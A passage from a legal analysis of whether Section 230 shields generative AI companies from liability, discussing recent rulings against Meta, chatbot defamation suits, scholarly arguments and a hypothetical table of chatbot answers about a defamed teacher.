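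The Suddeth complaint alleged that the scammers alone made the ads, which they had uploaded. The plaintiffs argued that Meta still "developed the content" by using machine learning to show it to the people most likely to respond. Seeborg disagreed, reasoning that it was the scammers who decided to steal the advisers' identities and lie about their endorsements, and that Meta's targeting tools were "content neutral on their own." He relied on the Greer decision and on the Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling for Grindr, which had matched an underage boy with adult men who assaulted him. He held that Section 230 barred most of the claims, dismissed the rest for other reasons, and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint.

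The two results fit Gorsuch's distinction between arranging content and generating it, but Seeborg reached them through the material contribution test and the "neutral tools" language that Gorsuch had criticized. *Suddeth* does not cite Gorsuch's remark. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *California v. Meta* and Thomas's Snapchat dissent, which Gorsuch joined, do not mention it either.

The two rulings are also limited in what they settle. The company has to establish a Section 230 defense, so at this stage plaintiffs need only allege facts that put it in dispute. Seeborg found only that the investors in *Bouck* had alleged that Meta's AI wrote the ads that deceived them, not that it had done so. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* had not alleged this. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that *Bouck* does not bind other courts and that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

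The investors' success was also short-lived. On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 federal law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements connected with securities trades. Meta's Section 230 defense had failed on the theory that it helped write the ads. Meta argued that, under the same theory, the suit was about its own false statements and the 1998 law barred it. Seeborg agreed. In July the same district court dismissed two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, for the same reason. This problem arises only in securities cases, and the dismissal did not withdraw what Seeborg had written about Section 230.

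### Suits over chatbots and AI-made images

A chatbot's false statement about a real person is closer to Gorsuch's example of a polemic than the output of an advertising tool, which mixes a customer's material with the company's. But the first rulings in such cases have been about defamation law. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had received a ChatGPT answer that falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and the judge found, without relying on Section 230, that Walters had not proved defamation.

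In *Starbuck v. Google*, conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him and linked him to a white supremacist. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she wrote that it opened "a new frontier for defamation law" but that its early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents. The article mentions no Section 230 defense. Google could be held liable for Bard's statements without a court ever deciding whether Section 230 protects them, a question its lawyer did not have to address in 2023.

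Lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, raise the same problem with images. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualized images of her that Grok had made at users' request. If Seeborg's reasoning about the scammers' requests is right, asking for an image does not make the user its only creator.

### Why appeals may be slow

A Ninth Circuit ruling in August 2026 affects how soon appeals courts will take up these questions. *California v. Meta* combined thousands of suits claiming that Facebook and Instagram were addictive and harmed young people. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others, and Meta tried to appeal immediately. It argued that Section 230 gives a company immunity from suit, a right to avoid trial entirely, which an appeal after trial could not restore.

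The Ninth Circuit disagreed and dismissed the appeal. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the panel that Section 230 is a defense to liability, and that a company that wrongly loses on it can appeal after the final judgment. She noted that Congress had explicitly created immunity from suit in other statutes, and that the Tenth Circuit, Gorsuch's former court, had reached the same result in 2016. Earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had sometimes called Section 230 an "immunity from suit," but the phrase was not binding because the court had never had to decide whether it was accurate.

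In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) criticized the decision. She argued that small services without Meta's money would have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 ultimately bars, and would take down users' speech to avoid them. That cost is real, though a trial judge can still dismiss a case early or permit an immediate appeal.

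The ruling affects when each side can appeal a Section 230 decision about generative AI. If a judge dismisses a plaintiff's whole case under Section 230, the plaintiff can appeal right away, but a company that loses the same motion, as Meta did in *Bouck*, usually has to wait until the case ends. Many cases settle or fail on other grounds first. Trial court rulings that deny protection to AI-written text could therefore accumulate for years before the Ninth Circuit reviews one.

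## Whether a chatbot's answer is its maker's own content

Most scholars who have written about chatbots think Section 230 does not protect the companies that make them. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) calls this "the scholarly consensus." But these scholars' reasons differ, and lead to different results when a chatbot repeats or summarizes what someone else wrote.

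### Perault and Miers

The debate began on Lawfare, a legal website, the day after the *Gonzalez* argument. In *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT*, Matt Perault (2023) argued that a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, helps to "develop" content when it drafts text for a user. In his view, that makes the company deploying it an information content provider. He contrasted this with Twitter, which does not draft its users' tweets, and Google, most of whose results only identify existing pages. He thought a company might keep its protection if the model only ranked search results or picked a passage to highlight, a distinction close to the one Gorsuch drew.

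Perault quoted Gorsuch's sentences about poetry and polemics, but introduced them as a statement that LLMs "would likely not receive Section 230 protections," even though the quotation includes Gorsuch's words "Let's assume that's right." Perault had already been thinking about the issue before Gorsuch's remark, according to Lawfare's introduction to a later podcast debate. In 2024, GZERO Media ended the quotation just before those words of assumption.

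His opponent on the podcast was Jess Miers, then a lawyer at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. She argued for protection in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She mentioned that Gorsuch had raised the issue, but based her argument on earlier court decisions and did not address his reasoning.

Miers argued that ChatGPT's output is made entirely of other people's text from the web. Courts had protected Google's search snippets on that basis, and also its autocomplete suggestions, which show only that other people have connected a name with certain words. She added that ChatGPT writes nothing until a user asks it to, and compared it to the open comments box on Roommates.com. When a reader asked about answers that appear nowhere on the internet, she replied that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that the better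 one was that the user creates the content by writing the query.

That comparison fails because users of Roommates.com wrote the words in the box. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a neighbor has a criminal record writes only the question, not any accusation in the reply. Her practical argument is more persuasive. She warned that without protection, people could bait a chatbot into an unlawful answer and then sue over it, and small developers could not afford to fight the cases. Perault shared much of that concern, though he thought the statute did not provide the protection.

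### Cox and Volokh against protection

Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden when both were in the House of Representatives, agreed with Perault. In a 2023 comment to the Washington Post, quoted in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026), he said the law protects a service only if it did not help create or develop the content. If ChatGPT creates something unlawful, he said, "Section 230 will not be a defense." He did not cite Gorsuch. Wyden was also skeptical, according to *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI* (Jurecic, Perault and colleagues, 2023).

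As a textualist, Gorsuch would probably give this little weight. Cox's wording is also stricter than the material contribution test, under which a website could add a harmless headline to a user's unlawful post and keep its protection.

Law professor Eugene Volokh applied that test in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog he founded. He cited Perault but not Gorsuch, and argued that a company whose program makes a false accusation out of text containing no such accusation has surely contributed to what makes the accusation unlawful. In response to the remixing argument, he wrote that he would still be responsible for a defamatory post if he composed it by copying each word from a different web page.

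Volokh also argued that someone defamed in a user's post can at least sue the user, but a chatbot's false accusation has no human author to sue. Protecting the company would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone." Volokh conceded that the right to sue a user may be worth little in practice, because the user may be anonymous, abroad or broke. The argument still matters because it fits the word "another" in (c)(1), which requires some other provider.

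Brown asks whether the chatbot itself could be that other provider, with its own legal status. This is difficult because (f)(3) refers to a "person or entity," and Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that AI systems are neither.

A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not raised Section 230 as a defense in a suit against it, and took this as a sign that such companies doubt the defense would work. This is only weak evidence, since a defendant can have tactical reasons for leaving out a defense.

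### What "digest" means

The word "digest," one of the functions in (f)(4) that Gorsuch quoted, supports a better textual argument for protection than the ones Miers made. To digest a text is to condense and organize it. Lawyers in 1996 would have known the word from case digests, reference books that summarize court decisions. A program that reads ten articles and writes a paragraph summarizing them is digesting them in this sense, even if every sentence is new. Gorsuch's distinction therefore can't depend only on whether the words are new.

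But a digest must have an original to be checked against, as a summary of an article does. A model that writes a poem about the sea is not summarizing the thousands of poems in its training data. Volokh made a similar distinction in a footnote, based on work by the law professor Derek Bambauer. He wrote that a program may still be immune if it accurately restates its sources, even in different words, but that he was concerned with programs that produce new meaning.

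"Analyze," another word on the list, could cause more trouble because an analysis usually reaches conclusions that its sources do not contain. If the list protected every conclusion a program drew, it would cover much of what chatbots write and leave little for "creation or development" in (f)(3) to cover. A court could avoid this by reading both words as descriptions of what a service does and still asking, under (c)(1), who provided the particular statement. The government's lawyer took roughly that position in *Gonzalez*.

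### Answers that depend on the design

Henderson and colleagues reject a single rule for all chatbots. They place generative models on a spectrum from search engine to creative engine, and think protection should depend on how a system produces its answers:

- A system that only quotes existing pages has the best claim to protection, because it resembles the search snippets that courts have already protected.
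- A system that looks up pages and paraphrases them is harder to classify. It has sources, but it can also state things that none of them contain.
- A basic model that writes from patterns in its training data will often have no protection. It has a better claim when it repeats that data nearly word for word, or reuses material from the user's prompt.

They also think that training can weaken a company's protection under Section 230. Companies pay contractors to write sample answers that make a model safer and more accurate, and the more of this material a model learns from, the more its output looks like the company's own speech. A company that did nothing might therefore be better protected than one that tried to improve its model. Section 230 was meant to end the similar penalty created by the Prodigy ruling. The authors suggest relying on (c)(2), which protects good-faith removal of objectionable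 material, so that efforts to clean up a model do not add to a company's liability.

Their point about sources is more convincing than their point about training. Suppose a contractor writes a sample answer about cooking to train a chatbot, and the chatbot later makes a false statement about a teacher. Under the material contribution test, the sample answer does not make that statement any more the company's own content.

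Henderson and colleagues quote Gorsuch at length in a footnote, including his assumption. They say that a rule that Section 230 never covers generative models is "seemingly favored by Justice Gorsuch," but his reasoning does not go that far, since a chatbot that only found and quoted pages would stay within the listed functions. Gorsuch was probably closer to their position than they thought.

Practicing lawyers have reached similar conclusions without citing Gorsuch. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the law firm's advice to clients, compares a protected service to a pipe owner who isn't responsible for the water. The firm thinks companies have a good defense when generative AI helps to organize or moderate users' posts, and cites a 2024 California ruling that X did not lose its protection by moderating with AI. It is less confident about tools that transform posts or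 write something new. It advises companies to separate hosting from generating, document how outputs derive from users' speech, and keep their tools neutral, though neutrality would not help much under Gorsuch's reasoning.

The user also helps shape a chatbot's answer. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI Is Doomed*, lists four ways the law could treat the output: as published by the model's operator, as the work of the user who gave the instructions, as a joint creation of model and user, or as something for which neither is responsible. He notes that joint creation has no clear legal precedent. It fits how people use chatbots, but it would not obviously help the companies, because being responsible "in part" is enough to make a company a content provider under (f)(3).

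Miers has since come to a similar view. Now a law professor at the University of Akron, she told Brown that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing" rather than merely remixing other people's content. She said this makes developers at least partial creators, which puts them outside Section 230. She still thinks it would be hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. She now wants Congress to create a new immunity for generative AI that accounts for its mixed authorship. In her 2023 essay, she thought companies already had such protection.

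### One question, six answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Dana Reed, a teacher, has a criminal record. She doesn't, but a local blog falsely reports that she was convicted of theft, and another Dana Reed, in a different state, was convicted of fraud. The table applies Gorsuch's distinction, the statutory word "digest," and the material contribution test to six possible answers. It is an analysis of how the reasoning would work, not a report of what Gorsuch or any court has decided.

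| The chatbot's answer | Gorsuch's distinction | "Digest" | Material contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to the blog | Protected as picking and choosing | Not needed | Protected, because the accusation is the blog's |
| The blog's sentence, word for word | Protected as picking and choosing | Not needed | Protected, unless the excerpt changes the meaning |
| An accurate summary of the blog post | Probably protected | Fits | Probably protected, because the falsehood is the blog's |
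| A summary that confuses the two women | Unclear | Fits only if a botched digest counts | Probably unprotected |
| An invented conviction for arson | Unprotected | Does not fit, with nothing to digest | Unprotected |
| A false accusation the user asked for | Unprotected if the software composes it | Fits only if it condenses the user's own text | Depends on who supplied the falsehood |

The link and the quotation are the easiest cases. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man searched for his name on Google and found a result that wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, which had reproduced someone else's text with small automated changes such as different spacing. A quotation can still mislead. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that, when asked what to do during a seizure, quoted a medical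 site's list of things not to do. If the blog had added that the theft report was a mistake and the chatbot left that out, the omission would be the chatbot's contribution.

Commentators disagree about whether Section 230 protects the accurate summary. Volokh thinks it may be immune, while Perault counts drafting text to summarize search results as development. Crowell & Moring warns that even a summary of users' reviews may be new content. Volokh has the better argument on these facts because the false claim came from the blog, Reed can sue the blogger, and the chatbot added nothing that hurt her.

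The confused summary is the hardest case for Gorsuch's distinction. Each fact comes from a real source, and the software added only the false connection between them. That connection is what harms Reed, and no one else made it, although one could say that a bad digest is still a digest, just as a bad translation is still a translation. *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* (Villanueva, 2026) discusses a Fourth Circuit decision that Section 230 did not bar claims against a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly introduced errors. That reasoning would count against the chatbot.

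This kind of mistake has already led to lawsuits. In 2023 a man sued Microsoft, alleging that an AI summary on Bing had mixed facts about him with those about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. In 2026 a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, after they had confused two publishers with disreputable companies. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content, but under German law, not Section 230, and Google said it would appeal, according to Techdirt's *Liability stories*.

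Of the six, the invented conviction is closest to Gorsuch's example of an AI-generated polemic. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) describes a pending case in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google's AI Overview falsely said the state attorney general had sued the company, and that it cited sources containing no such claim. Baughman, who does not cite Gorsuch, argues that the remixing defense should fail if a plaintiff can prove that the false claim appeared nowhere before the chatbot made it.

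The last answer depends on what the user typed. If the user wrote out the theft accusation and asked for the spelling to be corrected, the falsehood is the user's, and the company has a good claim to protection. If the user asked only for "something terrible about Dana Reed" and the software produced an accusation of arson, the software supplied what was unlawful. Judge Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck* about the scammers' requests supports that result. Reed might still lose, because a user who asked for a lie knows it is a lie, and Reed's reputation may not suffer until someone passes it on. Volokh told First Amendment Watch, in *Eugene Volokh on Section 230, Generative AI and the First Amendment*, that a user who knowingly spread such a falsehood could be liable for libel.

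### What Congress has considered

Congress could settle these cases by amending the statute, and the Congressional Research Service set out the options in *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023). The paper mentions comments at a Supreme Court argument and links to the *Gonzalez* transcript, but does not name Gorsuch. It finds support for both sides in past cases. Cases on search snippets and autocomplete favor the companies, while *FTC v. Accusearch* favors their opponents, because the website in that case lost protection for having paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records. The paper concludes that "details will matter," including how a product generates its output and which part of that output is allegedly illegal. It adds that a court could deny protection without using the neutral tools test, by finding that the AI provider created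 the output. Gorsuch had suggested much the same in *Gonzalez*.

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a simpler rule, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Hawley told Axios (*First look*, 2023) that Congress should not "make the same mistakes with generative AI" as it had with big technology companies.

The bill would have removed protection whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the word "use" extends the bill beyond companies that make AI. If a social network used generative AI to translate a user's defamatory post accurately, Gorsuch's distinction would probably leave the network protected, because translating is on the list in (f)(4) and the user made the accusation. Under the bill,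 the network could lose that protection because it used AI.

Brown, who does not mention Gorsuch, calls such a blanket rule "a big mistake." She accepts that Section 230 may not protect AI companies in most cases, but thinks protection should depend on the application, the user's role and the developer's safeguards. She also thinks small companies might withdraw useful tools if they had no protection. Her objection is strongest against the bill's treatment of companies that merely use AI. It is weaker when a chatbot invents a conviction, because the company would probably have no protection under existing law.

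Perault suggested giving AI companies a narrow immunity that would expire after two years, with exceptions for some federal crimes and arrangements for researchers to study the models' output. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, agreed with his reading of Section 230 but argued that nobody had yet justified a special shield for LLMs.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill did not become law. In September 2025, Hawley was still saying that victims and parents should be able to sue AI companies, in an interview reported in Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*. By then much of the attention had moved to children's safety. In April 2026, families who said chatbots had harmed their children urged Senate committees to adopt strict safeguards, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*. In August, Crowell & Moring was still basing its advice to clients on the 1996 text,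 and expected the courts to decide how it applies to generative AI.
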